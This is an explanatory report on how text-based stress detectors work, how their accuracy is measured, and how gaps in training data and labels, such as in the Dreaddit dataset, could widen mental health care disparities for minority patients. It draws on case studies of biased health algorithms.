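# Stress detection from text and unequal healthcare: how gaps in training data harm minority patients, and how to evaluate a detector before clinical use

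## What stress detectors do and who already receives less mental health care

A stress detector is a language model that takes a person's writing, or a transcript of their speech, and outputs a score or label for psychological stress. Researchers have built these detectors mostly from social media posts, and some have suggested that health services could use them to find people who need help. The detectors could miss people from minority groups. Developers trained many of them on data that includes few members of these groups, and some work less well for those groups. Several of the same groups already get less mental health treatment than White people. Research on stress detectors is still limited, so some of the evidence comes from depression detectors, which use similar models but learn from different labels.

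### Stress, depression and anxiety

Stress is the strain a person feels when they face demands they are not sure they can meet. *Dreaddit* (Turcan and McKeown, 2019) introduced a set of Reddit posts that developers often use to train stress detectors. The researchers told annotators to look for "mental or emotional strain or tension" brought on by difficult circumstances, and to count it only where the writer also felt bad about it. This rule excluded stress that the writer welcomed, such as nerves about a first date.

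Depression and anxiety disorders are diagnosed using set criteria. The US Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA) runs the country's main household survey of mental health, and its *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) gives the survey's working definitions. A respondent has had a major depressive episode if, for two weeks or longer, they felt depressed or lost interest in daily activities for most of the day nearly every day, and also had problems with things like sleep, eating, energy, concentration or self-worth. For anxiety, the survey uses the GAD-7, which asks seven questions about symptoms in the past two weeks, such as nervousness, restlessness and worry that is hard to control. The answers add up to a score from 0 to 21, and a score of 10 or more means moderate or severe symptoms.

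Unlike anxiety and depression, stress has no official diagnostic cut-off. It usually has a cause the person can name, it often ends when the cause does, and most people who feel it are not ill. But the three look alike in writing. Someone who lies awake because they are about to lose their home might be stressed, anxious, depressed or all of these, and would use many of the same words in each case. A model trained to detect one may therefore well respond to another, so a result about depression detectors is only indirect evidence about stress detectors.

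Health services have reason to care about stress even when it doesn't amount to a diagnosis, because too much of it is associated with poor physical and mental health. Turcan and McKeown point out that the established physical measures, such as cortisol in saliva or electrical recordings of the brain, need equipment or the person in the room. Text is often already available, in messages to a clinic or a chat with a support service. However, Ivey and Gauch (2023) acknowledge in *Improving Minority Stress Detection with Emotions* that the most accurate detection still comes from physiological signals.

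### From text to flag

Suppose a patient writes to a clinic: "I haven't slept properly since the letter about the rent came." The simplest detector that Ivey and Gauch tested puts a small classification layer on top of BERT, a general language model that Google released in 2018. A detector of that type works like this:

1. Software cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words.
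2. BERT turns each token into a list of several hundred numbers and then adjusts each list in light of the words around it. "Letter" near "rent" ends up with different numbers from "letter" near "love". One list, call it *h*, stands for the whole message.
3. The classification layer multiplies each number in *h* by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1. In symbols, *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w·h* + *b*)), where *w* is the set of weights and *b* a constant.
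4. The system compares the score with a threshold that somebody chose beforehand. In research this is often 0.5.
5. If the score is above the threshold, the system flags the message. What happens next is up to the people who run it.

The weights come from training on labelled examples. For a text that annotators labelled as stressed, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log *p*, which moves the score towards 1. For a text labelled as not stressed, it moves the score towards 0. The model therefore learns whatever wording distinguished the two sets of texts in its training data, and it has no other basis for detecting stress. If a group describes its troubles in ways that rarely occur in the data, the score depends on how closely those descriptions happen to resemble those of other groups.

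The oldest approach to detecting stress uses Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a collection of word lists, to calculate the share of a text that falls into categories such as sadness or anxiety. A simple classifier then weighs those shares. Stressed writing differs modestly from other writing on these measures. Turcan and McKeown found that negative-emotion words made up 3.5% of the words in stressed passages and 1.8% in the others, while first-person pronouns made up 9.8% and 6.5%. The next approach was fine-tuning, in which developers take a model that has already learned general patterns of language, such as BERT, and train it further on labelled examples. MentalBERT is a version of BERT that its developers trained on more than 13 million sentences from mental health forums on Reddit before fine-tuning it. The newest approach needs no stress-specific training. A developer instructs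 a large language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, to judge whether the writer is stressed. This is quick to set up, but the model may answer only "yes" or "no", which leaves the developer with no score to check and no threshold to adjust.

### Measuring how often a detector is right

Testing a detector requires a reference standard, which is a questionnaire, clinical interview or annotator's judgement that the tester treats as the truth. In a hypothetical group of 100 patients, 20 are stressed by that standard.

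| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not stressed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of stressed patients whom the detector flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without stress whom it does not flag, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who are stressed, here 16 of 24, or 67%. A clinician who receives the flags will notice the positive predictive value first, because a third of the flags are wrong.

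Research papers often report F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. Here it is 73%. F1 depends on how common stress is in the test data, even when the detector stays the same. If 50 of the 100 patients were stressed, F1 would rise to 84%, with sensitivity still at 80% and specificity at 90%. Roughly half the passages in Turcan and McKeown's test data are stressed, probably a much larger share than in most clinics' inboxes, so F1 scores from such data can overstate how well a detector would perform in a clinic.

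AUC (the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against false alarms) is calculated from the scores without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen stressed patient scores higher than a randomly chosen unstressed one, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table gives 1,600 such pairs (20 times 80), so an AUC of 0.85 would mean the stressed patient scores higher in 1,360 of them. Calibration is agreement between predicted and actual risk. In a well-calibrated detector, about 30% of the patients who score 30% should turn out to be stressed. A detector can have a good AUC and poor calibration. For example, halving every score leaves the AUC unchanged because the patients keep their order, but the scores no longer match the risks, and an old threshold will miss people it used to catch.

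All these figures are averages. Suppose 5 of the 20 stressed patients belong to a minority group, and the detector's 4 misses are all among them. Its overall sensitivity is still a respectable 80%, but its sensitivity is 100% for the majority and only 20% for the minority.

### Minority stress

Stress detectors are also likely to have trouble with minority groups because some of these groups' stress has a different source. The standard account is Meyer's *Prejudice, Social Stress, and Mental Health in Lesbian, Gay, and Bisexual Populations* (2003). Meyer's meta-analyses found more mental disorder among lesbian, gay and bisexual people than among heterosexual people, and Meyer attributes the excess to the hostile surroundings that stigma and prejudice create.

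Minority stress in this model differs from ordinary stress in three ways. It adds to the job losses and bereavements that everyone faces, so a stigmatised person has more to adapt to than a similar person without the stigma. It is chronic because it rests on fairly stable social structures. It also originates in those structures, whereas ordinary stress can come from a single event in one person's life. A diagram in a later lecture by Meyer (2012) accordingly puts general stressors in a separate box from the minority stress processes.

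Meyer arranges these processes from distal to proximal, or from outside events to what goes on in a person's mind. The most distal are acts of prejudice such as discrimination and violence. These do not depend on how victims see themselves, so a woman who has a relationship with another woman but does not call herself a lesbian can still be attacked as one. The more proximal processes are, in order, expecting rejection and constantly watching for it, hiding one's orientation, and turning society's contempt on oneself. The model also includes the protection a community can give through support and places where the stigma does not apply. Meyer acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on the exact list of processes. By then, others had applied the same idea to Black Americans' experience of racism.

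The proximal processes seem hardest for a detector to recognize. A post about a beating contains words that most people would link to stress, but a post about never mentioning one's partner at work may not. People also avoid writing about what they conceal. Ivey and Gauch warn that a detector that does worse on minority stress could widen existing gaps in care.

### Who needs care and who gets it

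In the 2025 survey, SAMHSA (2026) estimated that 20.6% of US adults, or 54.6 million people, had a mental illness in the past year, and that 50.9% of them received treatment. Treatment included medication, counselling, telehealth and care in prison. Among Black adults, 17.2% had a mental illness and 40.5% of them received treatment, according to Black Health's *Mental Health Treatment for Black Adults* (2026), which transcribes SAMHSA's detailed tables.

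The fullest official comparison between racial groups uses slightly older data. In the table below, the share of adults with a mental illness comes from SAMHSA's *Any Mental Illness or Serious Thoughts of Suicide in the Past Year* (2025), which pools data from 2022 to 2024. The treatment figures are for 2024 and come from SAMHSA's *Mental Health Treatment among People Who Had a Mental Health Condition* (2025).

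| Group | Had a mental illness | Of those, treated | Adjusted odds of treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 24.6% | 57.9% | 1.00 (reference) |
| Multiracial | 35.8% | 52.0% | 0.84 (not significant) |
| Hispanic | 20.9% | 44.1% | 0.62 |
| Black | 20.0% | 38.5% | 0.47 |
| Asian | 17.3% | 32.5% | 0.31 |

Odds are the number of people treated for each person untreated, so 0.47 means that a Black adult's odds of treatment were slightly less than half a White adult's. SAMHSA adjusted for age, sex, education, region, type of county and poverty, which barely changed the gaps. It did not adjust for health insurance or severity of illness, either of which might explain some of the difference. Teenagers show the same pattern. Among those with a major depressive episode, 67.7% of White, 53.2% of Hispanic and 44.7% of Black adolescents received treatment.

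The rise from 38.5% in 2024 to 40.5% in 2025 among Black adults does not show progress, because the two years are not comparable. According to SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*, the agency changed the treatment questions in mid-2024 and also adopted a new model for estimating mental illness. SAMHSA predicts illness from survey answers, after checking a sample against clinical interviews. It does not count doctors' diagnoses, so these figures cannot show who goes undiagnosed. If the predictions are less accurate for some groups, they will also misstate those groups' need, which is much the same problem that a stress detector has. The survey figures establish that lower need does not explain the gap for Black adults. They do not establish that the cause is access, as Black Health concludes, though it may be.

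England has a similar gap. In the 2023/4 national survey, 47.7% of people aged 16 to 74 with symptoms of a common mental health condition were in treatment, and Asian and Black people were less likely to be treated, according to *Mental health treatment and service use*. The Centre for Mental Health's *What does the Adult Psychiatric Morbidity Survey tell us* reports that 18.4% of White British people, 8.1% of Black people and 4.1% of Asian people were in treatment. These appear to be shares of everyone in each group, not just those with symptoms. The survey found similar rates of illness across ethnic groups, though the samples were small.

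Lesbian, gay and bisexual adults are an exception to the pattern of minorities getting less mental health care. Among adults with a mental illness, 63.1% of this group receive treatment, compared with 52.1% overall, according to *Mental Health Care Matters* (2025), a fact sheet from the National Alliance on Mental Illness. That still leaves more than a third untreated, and the figure does not cover transgender people as a group. Sexual minorities also have a higher need for care. In Maine's 2025 school survey, Maine CDC found that LGBTQ+ high school students were twice as likely as their peers to report feeling sad or hopeless for two weeks or more. Nationally, Metro Weekly reported persistent sadness or hopelessness in more than three in five LGBTQ high school students, while Connecticut Public (2024) reported a figure of 40% for all students in 2023.

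SAMHSA found that among US adults who felt they needed treatment and did not get it, 72.9% thought they should have coped on their own, 61.4% expected it to cost too much and 44.9% did not know how or where to get it. Because these people already knew that something was wrong, a flag from a stress detector would be useful to them only if it led to an appointment they could afford.

### Where text-based detection is in use

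Software that searches text for distress is used daily, mostly outside clinics and mostly to find suicide risk. Crisis Text Line, a US charity that people contact by text message, has for years used machine learning to move the people at highest risk to the front of its queue. Gaggle and GoGuardian sell schools software that scans what pupils write on school accounts for signs of self-harm. Some mental health apps check messages for crisis language so they can refer users to a hotline. Employers can buy sentiment analysis of staff surveys and messages, which more often measures a team's mood than one person's stress. These tools use much of the pipeline described above but predict a different label.

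Clinical use of stress detection from text still appears to be at the research stage. Ivey and Gauch propose using it to trigger automated help for people at risk and to screen for conditions that accompany minority stress, such as heart disease. Their experiments used Reddit posts and did not affect anyone's care.

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they are just stressed or really ill is already using it as a stress detector, with a threshold that no clinic has chosen. Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, a guide for primary care providers, warn that people increasingly rely on generative AI to assess their symptoms and may mistake its output for professional advice. Gore (2026), in *Black adults turn to AI for mental health despite doubts*, reports that Black Americans are doing so because other care is hard to reach, even though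 they fear the technology is racially biased.

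## Trace how a detector's error would change a patient's care

A stress detector can miss a patient who is stressed or flag one who isn't. The harm from either error depends on what the clinic does with a flag, so accuracy alone doesn't show how harmful a detector is. For example, a missed patient might wait longer for care in one clinic but receive none in another.

### What misses and false alarms lead to

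Suppose a clinic screens patients by running every incoming message through the detector and phoning the people it flags. If the detector misses a patient who hasn't slept since she got a letter about her rent, nobody phones her. She probably doesn't know that the clinic screened her message, so she can't question the result. The miss doesn't harm her if her doctor would have asked about her sleep anyway. But if the doctor takes the absence of a flag as reassurance and doesn't ask, she is worse off than she would have been without the detector. A false alarm in screening usually leads to an unwanted phone call and some awkward questions.

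For some patients, the clinic's response to a flag is itself dangerous. A teenager who hasn't told his family that he is gay might write to a clinic about the strain of hiding his boyfriend. If the clinic phones his home, or puts the reason for the flag in a record his parents can open, they may find out that he is gay. This can happen whether the flag is correct or false. This harm is an inference, and there seems to be no evidence on how often it happens. But software can already identify sexual orientation from clinical text. *Development of a natural language-processing application for LGBTQ+ status* describes a program that does this across a database of mental health records, with 84% accuracy on 100 hand-checked sentences. Some of its false positives came from notes about somebody else, such as a brother who had been bullied for being gay.

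In triage, everyone has already asked for help and the detector sets the order, much as Crisis Text Line's model does for suicide risk. Someone will eventually read every message, so a miss delays care. With one counsellor spending ten minutes on each person, a patient who belongs third in the queue should wait 20 minutes, but if a miss puts them 25th, they wait four hours. A false alarm does little harm to the patient it concerns, who is seen early, but it delays everyone they were moved ahead of.

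False alarms do more harm when appointments are scarce. Suppose a detector flags 24 patients, 16 of them stressed, and the clinic has 12 counselling places. If the clinic assigns the places at random among the flagged patients, on average 8 will go to stressed patients and 4 to patients who aren't stressed, leaving 8 stressed patients without one. If it gives the places to the patients with the highest scores instead, a group that the detector tends to score low will lose places even when its members are above the threshold. A stressed patient whom the detector misses is in effect refused counselling, and may never learn why.

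Continuous monitoring, in which software reads everything a person writes on an account, gives the detector many chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, someone who writes 200 of them a year has an 87% chance of at least one false alarm that year, assuming the errors are independent. Reading many messages should help with misses, because the detector may catch a later message after missing an earlier one, but it doesn't help a patient whose usual way of describing trouble scores low every time.

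Monitoring also seems the use most likely to lead to coercion, particularly if staff treat a stress flag as a sign of danger and send someone to the patient's home. In *Stigma, race, and testimonial injustice in mental health detention*, professionals who work on compulsory detention under the Mental Health Act 1983 said that colleagues and police treated Black men as inherently risky. One described a man who shouted that he would not go to hospital. Two officers burst in to restrain him, though she thought he didn't need restraining, and 15 officers eventually came and blocked three roads. The pattern may continue in hospital. MDedge reported on the records of 29,739 psychiatric inpatients, which showed that staff restrained Black patients more often and for longer. Neither case involved a stress detector, but they suggest that a false alarm that only inconveniences one patient could seriously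 endanger another.

### How many stressed people get help

A simple model shows how a detector can help everyone and still widen a gap. Let *c* be the share of stressed people whom ordinary care finds, *s* the detector's sensitivity among the rest, and *u* the share of flagged people who then get help. The share of stressed people reached is:

reach = *c* + (1 − *c*) · *s* · *u*

These numbers are invented. *c*, *s* and *u* are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.70 for the majority, and 0.35, 0.60 and 0.50 for the minority. The minority therefore starts with less care, the detector works less well for it, and a smaller share of its flagged members get an appointment they can use.

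| Of 1,000 stressed people in each group | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care finds | 500 | 350 |
| Detector flags, out of the rest | 400 | 390 |
| Get help because of the flag | 280 | 195 |
| **Reached in total** | **780** | **545** |
| Detector misses | 100 | 260 |
| Flagged, but get no help | 120 | 195 |

Both groups gain from the detector, with reach rising from 50% to 78% in the majority and from 35% to 54.5% in the minority, but the gap between them grows from 15 to 23.5 points. Whether that counts as a worse outcome is partly a question of values, since nobody in the example has lost care. It also depends on the measure, and a developer could truthfully report whichever looked best. The minority's reach stays at about 70% of the majority's with or without the detector. But minority patients were 1.3 times as likely as majority patients to go without help before the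 detector, and they are 2.1 times as likely with it.

The natural remedy is to fix the model, but it isn't enough here.

| Situation | Majority reach | Minority reach | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 50% | 35% | 15 |
| Detector as described | 78% | 54.5% | 23.5 |
| Equal sensitivity (0.80) | 78% | 61% | 17 |
| Equal follow-up (0.70) | 78% | 62.3% | 15.7 |
| Equal sensitivity and follow-up | 78% | 71.4% | 6.6 |
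| Detector replaces ordinary care | 56% | 30% | 26 |

With equal sensitivity alone, the gap is still 17 points, larger than the 15 points before the clinic installed the detector. Equal follow-up alone leaves a slightly smaller gap, and the clinic, rather than the developer, controls follow-up. The gap shrinks well below 15 points only when both are equal. Each group is then left with the same fraction of its original unmet need, 1 − 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.44, so the gap falls to 44% of 15 points, or 6.6 points.

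The worst case is the last row, where the detector replaces ordinary care. Reach is then *s* · *u*, without *c*, assuming the detector is as sensitive for all stressed people as it was for those whom ordinary care missed. Reach still rises for the majority, to 56%, but falls for the minority, from 35% to 30%. A clinic is unlikely to announce such a replacement, but it could happen gradually if doctors stop asking about stress because they expect the software to catch it.

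The model leaves out false alarms, delays and whether the help works. It also treats the three quantities as independent, which probably overstates the detector's benefit. People whom ordinary care misses may write less openly, which would lower *s*, and *u* will fall if the detector produces more flags than the clinic has appointments.

### Health algorithms whose errors fell unevenly by race

We lack direct evidence that stress detectors have changed anyone's care, so the best guide is how other scores used in health care have affected patients. None of the tools below analysed a patient's own writing.

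The best-documented case is a commercial program that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for this help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

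The program made this error because it predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, which its makers used as a stand-in for need. Its cost predictions were accurate for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All of the patients had insurance, but the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work, mistrust and how doctors treat Black patients. The makers had left race out of the inputs, but this didn't help because the bias came from using costs to represent need.

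To see how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the cut-off for sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. The Black share of patients above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real program probably couldn't reach that figure, because the simulation used actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. In models the researchers trained themselves, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in national data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a prediction target that combined costs with health, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

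A review by doctors may not catch a detector's mistakes. They had a say in who joined the program but caught very few of the scoring mistakes. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same score bands would have given 26.9%.

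Obermeyer and colleagues measured the score, the patients' illnesses and enrolment in the program. They simulated how a fairer score would change enrolment. The harm to patients who missed out is inferred from the belief that these programs work. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the program on their health measures within the same year, so any such harm would probably take longer to appear, or would appear in outcomes they didn't measure.

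Suicide prediction is closer to stress detection, though the models here used health records and questionnaire answers. *Racial/Ethnic Disparities in the Performance of Prediction Models for Death by Suicide* (Coley, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) used almost 14 million outpatient mental health visits by 1.4 million patients in seven US health systems. The study used half the patients to build two models and the other half to test them. The first model, a logistic regression, adds up weighted risk factors, and the second, a random forest, combines many decision trees. Both estimated the chance of suicide within 90 days of a visit. Psychiatric News' *Suicide Prediction Models May Lead to Greater Racial Health Disparities* (2021) gives the AUC for every group. The counts of visits followed by suicide cover both halves of the data.

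| Recorded race or ethnicity | Visits followed by suicide | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,134 | 0.828 | 0.812 |
| Hispanic | 392 | 0.855 | 0.831 |
| Asian | 187 | 0.834 | 0.882 |
| Black | 65 | 0.775 | 0.786 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 21 | 0.599 | 0.642 |
| Not recorded | 313 | 0.640 | 0.676 |

The models worked at least as well for Hispanic and Asian patients as for White patients, so minority status alone doesn't predict failure. For Black patients, the AUC was only somewhat lower, but the sensitivity was much lower. If a clinic had followed up the 10% of visits with the highest scores from the logistic regression, it would have caught 62.2% of the visits by White patients that preceded a suicide and 10.0% of those by Black patients. A likely reason is that the same threshold applied to everyone. Suicides followed visits by Black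 patients about a fifth as often as visits by White patients, so Black patients' scores would tend to be lower and fewer would reach the threshold.

The 10.0% figure is based on very few deaths, and its confidence interval runs from 0% to 23%. *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction* reports that some models had zero sensitivity for Black patients, but this result is also based on small numbers. The test data included just one Black patient with a suicide attempt for one prediction task and twelve for another.

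Coley and colleagues measured only the difference in accuracy. The effect on patients' care is inferred, because no clinic was using these models. *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), published by their employer, Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, explains that Kaiser Permanente clinics use other models to predict suicide attempts. An audit of the one used in Washington found no racial or ethnic disparity in performance. Two models built from similar data can therefore differ in fairness, and a clinic won't know whether its model is fair until someone checks.

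Of the scores used in care, those on psychiatric wards are the most closely tied to coercion. Many wards use the Dynamic Appraisal of Situational Aggression (DASA), a checklist that nurses fill in to judge whether a patient will become violent in the next 24 hours. It has seven items, such as irritability and verbal threats, according to *Interventions following a high violence risk assessment score*. Each item present adds one point, and a total of four or more means high risk. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues (2024) compared these assessments with outcomes for 7,424 patients over 12,650 stays at a large Canadian psychiatric hospital between 2016 and 2022. The assessment matched the outcome in 76% of cases, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Some Systemic Factors May Cause Inequities in Risk Assessments* (2024), and accuracy was much lower for Black patients.

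Black, Indigenous and Middle Eastern patients were more likely than White patients to be assessed as high-risk and then not become violent. These differences shrank or lost statistical significance once Dharma and colleagues adjusted for diagnosis, housing and how the patient arrived. Patients brought in by police were 2.14 times as likely to receive an apparently false high-risk assessment as those who came on their own. The adjusted results don't rule out racial inequity in the score, because if police bring in Black patients more readily, adjusting for police admission removes part of the effect being studied. Dharma and colleagues see police admission, housing and severe illness as the main drivers of the inequities for minority patients. It is also unclear which high scores were false, since when a patient did not become violent, the score may have been wrong or nurses may have acted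 on it and calmed the situation.

JournalFeed, which summarises medical papers, describes a more recent study of nearly 193,000 adult visits to five Massachusetts emergency departments in 2023. Nurses gave Black patients high DASA scores more often than White patients, and Asian patients less often. JournalFeed calls the demographic bias minimal, but a difference in scores can't show whether there was bias without a record of who became violent. *Predictive Validity of DASA for Emergency Department Restraint* (2026) notes that scores at triage are linked to later behavioural interventions. This supports the idea that scores affect what staff do, though patients who score high may also simply need more intervention.

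### How missed patients distort the next training set

A detector's misses can also affect its successor. Suppose a clinic retrains its detector on its own records. It takes messages from patients whom clinicians recorded as stressed as positive examples, and everyone else's as negative ones. The loop then goes like this:

1. The detector misses a stressed patient, and ordinary care misses her too.
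2. Nobody assesses her, so her record contains no mention of stress.
3. Her message enters the next training set with the label "not stressed".
4. Training lowers the score for wording like hers.
5. The new detector is more likely to miss the next patient who writes that way.

In the invented example, the detector and ordinary care together leave 45.5% of stressed minority patients without help, against 22% of the majority. If records show stress only for patients who received help, those same shares would enter the training data labeled as not stressed. Dropping every patient the clinic hasn't assessed would avoid these false labels but reduce the minority's share of the stressed examples. If the minority makes up 20% of stressed patients, it would supply about 15% of those examples, or 12% if the detector had replaced ordinary care. Testing on the same records would hide the problem, because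 every stressed patient whom both the detector and the clinic missed would count as a correct negative.

This loop is plausible, but researchers do not yet seem to have measured it in a stress detector. Today's detectors mostly learn from public posts labelled by annotators, and those labels don't depend on who got care. The loop would start only if a clinic retrained its detector on data from its own patients.

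Other sources support parts of it. Obermeyer and colleagues measured how unequal care lowers Black patients' recorded need and therefore their scores. Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute offers three possible explanations for Coley's results: Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients may leave less data on suicide risk because they have trouble getting care, clinicians may underdiagnose those who do get it, and officials may record some suicides as accidents. Gregory Simon, a coauthor of the study, told Psychiatric News that the team could not say which was responsible, and that the sample may have been too small. Some groups are also nearly absent from the data. *Performance of Machine Learning Suicide Risk Models in an American Indian Population* notes that no American Indian or Alaska Native patients were reported in the validation sample of 77,973 patients for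 one earlier suicide model.

### The case that a detector could narrow the gap

Defenders of detectors can reply that the alternative, human judgement, is also biased. A detector applies the same weights to every message, is not affected by fatigue, and can process messages from patients whom no clinician has asked about distress. If clinicians overlook distress in some groups, even an imperfect detector might find patients they miss.

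There is decent evidence for the first half of this argument. *Bias Detection in Emergency Psychiatry* (Valentine, Lepow and colleagues, 2026) reports that Black patients in the US are more likely than others to receive a first schizophrenia diagnosis in an emergency department. Valentine and colleagues used a language model to label the negative sentences in psychiatric notes on 29,005 patients. They found that a higher share of negative sentences raised the odds of a schizophrenia diagnosis, and that accounting for this share weakened the effect of race. They treat the negative sentences as a measure of clinician bias, which is debatable, since a note about a severely ill patient may be negative because of the illness. In Israel, *Ethnic bias in risk assessment of patients with early-onset first episode psychosis* (2025) found signs that Jewish psychiatrists were overrating the immediate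 risk of Arab patients.

*Behavioral Health Flag Use by Race and Ethnicity* provides the most direct comparison of a tool with staff judgement. It found that, among young people in a children's emergency department with similar scores on an aggression checklist, staff were more likely to put a high-risk flag on the Black patients. If the department had based the flag only on the score, that difference would have disappeared. But any bias in how staff fill in the checklist would remain, and a study that takes the scores as given can't detect it.

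Obermeyer's results also support the defenders' case. Doctors barely corrected the racial imbalance in enrolment, while changing what the program predicted nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-risk group, so retraining a model may be easier than retraining several hundred clinicians. There is also some evidence that models add to clinicians' judgement. *Machine learning models boost clinicians’ ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a study of 89,957 patients at 12 hospitals in the Boston area. However, predictions could improve on average without improving for some groups.

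The second half of the argument, that a detector would find the people clinicians miss, is much less certain. A detector applies the same weights to every patient, so if those weights undervalue the way a group describes stress, it will be consistently wrong about that group. Clinicians differ, so a patient whom one doctor misjudges may do better with the next, but a patient whom a detector misjudges could get the same result at every clinic that uses it.

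The reach formula supports the defenders on one point. Ordinary care misses more of the minority, so a detector that is somewhat worse for minority patients can still reduce inequality. In the example, 65% of stressed minority patients are without care when the detector starts work, compared with 50% of the majority. The gap therefore narrows if *s* · *u* for the minority is more than 0.50 / 0.65, or 77%, of its value for the majority. In the example it is only 54% (0.30 against 0.56). If minority follow-up stayed at 50%, the detector would need a sensitivity above 86% for minority patients to narrow the gap, which is higher than the 80% it achieves for the majority. If the clinic raised follow-up to the majority's 70%, a sensitivity of 62% would be enough.

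## Check who is in the training data and what the labels record

The detector in the invented clinic found 80% of stressed majority patients but only 60% of stressed minority patients. A gap like that can come from whose writing the developer collected or from what the labellers counted as stress. An auditor can check both from the dataset and its documentation, without running the detector, so these checks should come first.

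### Why training neglects small groups

Training adjusts a detector's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples. When the examples come from several groups, that average is a weighted sum:

R = Σ share_g × R_g

Here R_g is the average error on group *g*, and share_g is the group's share of the training examples. If a minority wrote 5% of the examples, a change in its average error changes R by only 5% of that amount. If adjusting the model's weights would lower the majority's error by 0.01 and raise the minority's by 0.10, R would fall by 0.0095 − 0.005 = 0.0045, so training would make the adjustment. R would rise only if the minority's error increased by more than 19 times the drop in the majority's error.

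This does little harm if both groups express stress in the same way, because a change that helps one also helps the other. But a small group may use some wording of its own and have too few examples for a model to learn it. Dreaddit, the Reddit dataset described earlier, has 2,838 training examples. A group that wrote 5% of them would have about 142, and a phrase used in one in fifty of those would appear about three times. Three examples are weak evidence of whether a phrase goes with stress. Collecting more of the group's writing should fix this.

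More data from the majority can't fix a model's errors when the two groups mean different things by the same words. Suppose 20% of majority writers who say "I'm keeping busy" are stressed, compared with 60% of minority writers, who tend to say it when things are bad. If minority writers wrote 5% of these messages, 22% of the writers would be stressed overall, and a model that relies on the phrase would give everyone who used it a score of about 22%. Ten times as much majority data would lower that score to 20.2%, slightly worse for the minority. Equal numbers from each group would raise it to 40%, too high for the majority and too low for the minority. The model can only get both groups right if something else in the message shows which meaning applies.

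A developer can test whether a group has too few examples or some other problem by adding its examples in batches and measuring errors after each batch. If the group's error rate keeps falling, it probably had too few examples. If the rate levels off above the majority's, the group's words may relate to stress differently, or the labels may be faulty. *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze, 2021) reports a similar test, in which depression classifiers still made more errors on people of colour when every group had the same number of examples.

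### An audit of Dreaddit

Dreaddit is a good dataset to audit because researchers still use it. *Identifying Effective Strategies in Prompt Evolution for Stress and Emotion Prediction* (2026) cites it, and *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) used it to generate hypotheses about stress, such as that stressed posts contain more phrases like "can't fix" and "won't help". Hypotheses like this could reflect peculiarities in who wrote the posts.

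Turcan and McKeown collected 187,444 posts dated between January 2017 and November 2018 from ten subreddits covering abuse, relationships, anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and money problems. They sampled 4,000 five-sentence segments equally from these five areas and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to label them. They removed the work of people who failed check questions, along with segments that at least half the workers couldn't judge. That left 3,553 labelled segments, of which 52.3% were labelled "stress".

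Turcan and McKeown give no demographic information about the people who wrote the posts, so nobody can tell how many segments came from Black, gay or older writers, or measure a detector's accuracy on each group separately. None of the ten subreddits is specifically for a racial, sexual or gender minority. Someone might mention discrimination at work in r/anxiety, or hiding a relationship from their parents in r/relationships, but the dataset would include such posts only by chance. A detector trained on Dreaddit therefore needs a separate test on LGBTQ+ people's posts.

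The labels are also uncertain. At least five workers judged each segment, and the majority vote became the label. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.47, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The labels split almost evenly, so chance alone would give about 50% agreement, and a kappa of 0.47 means two workers agreed on roughly 74% of segments. All workers agreed on 39% of segments. For another 32%, the majority was three in five or less, but a three-to-two vote produces the same label as a unanimous one.

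Developers can drop texts with doubtful labels. Turcan and McKeown trained their best simple model only on segments where at least four in five workers agreed on the label, which raised its F1 from 77.4% to 79.8%. But they found that segments with high agreement had a less varied vocabulary. If workers tend to disagree about whether a minority's posts express stress, this filter would remove those posts first, and the overall F1 could still rise. An auditor should therefore ask which texts a developer discarded as well as which remain.

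Dreaddit's labels refer to expressed stress, because workers were told to judge what the author expressed and not whether the situation seemed stressful. In one segment, the writer describes a close friend with PTSD who phones after nightmares, and admits to struggling with what to say. The writer may well have been under strain, but didn't make it explicit enough for a 60% majority of the workers, who labeled the segment "not stress". A detector could match the labels perfectly and still miss people who feel much more stress than they express in writing.

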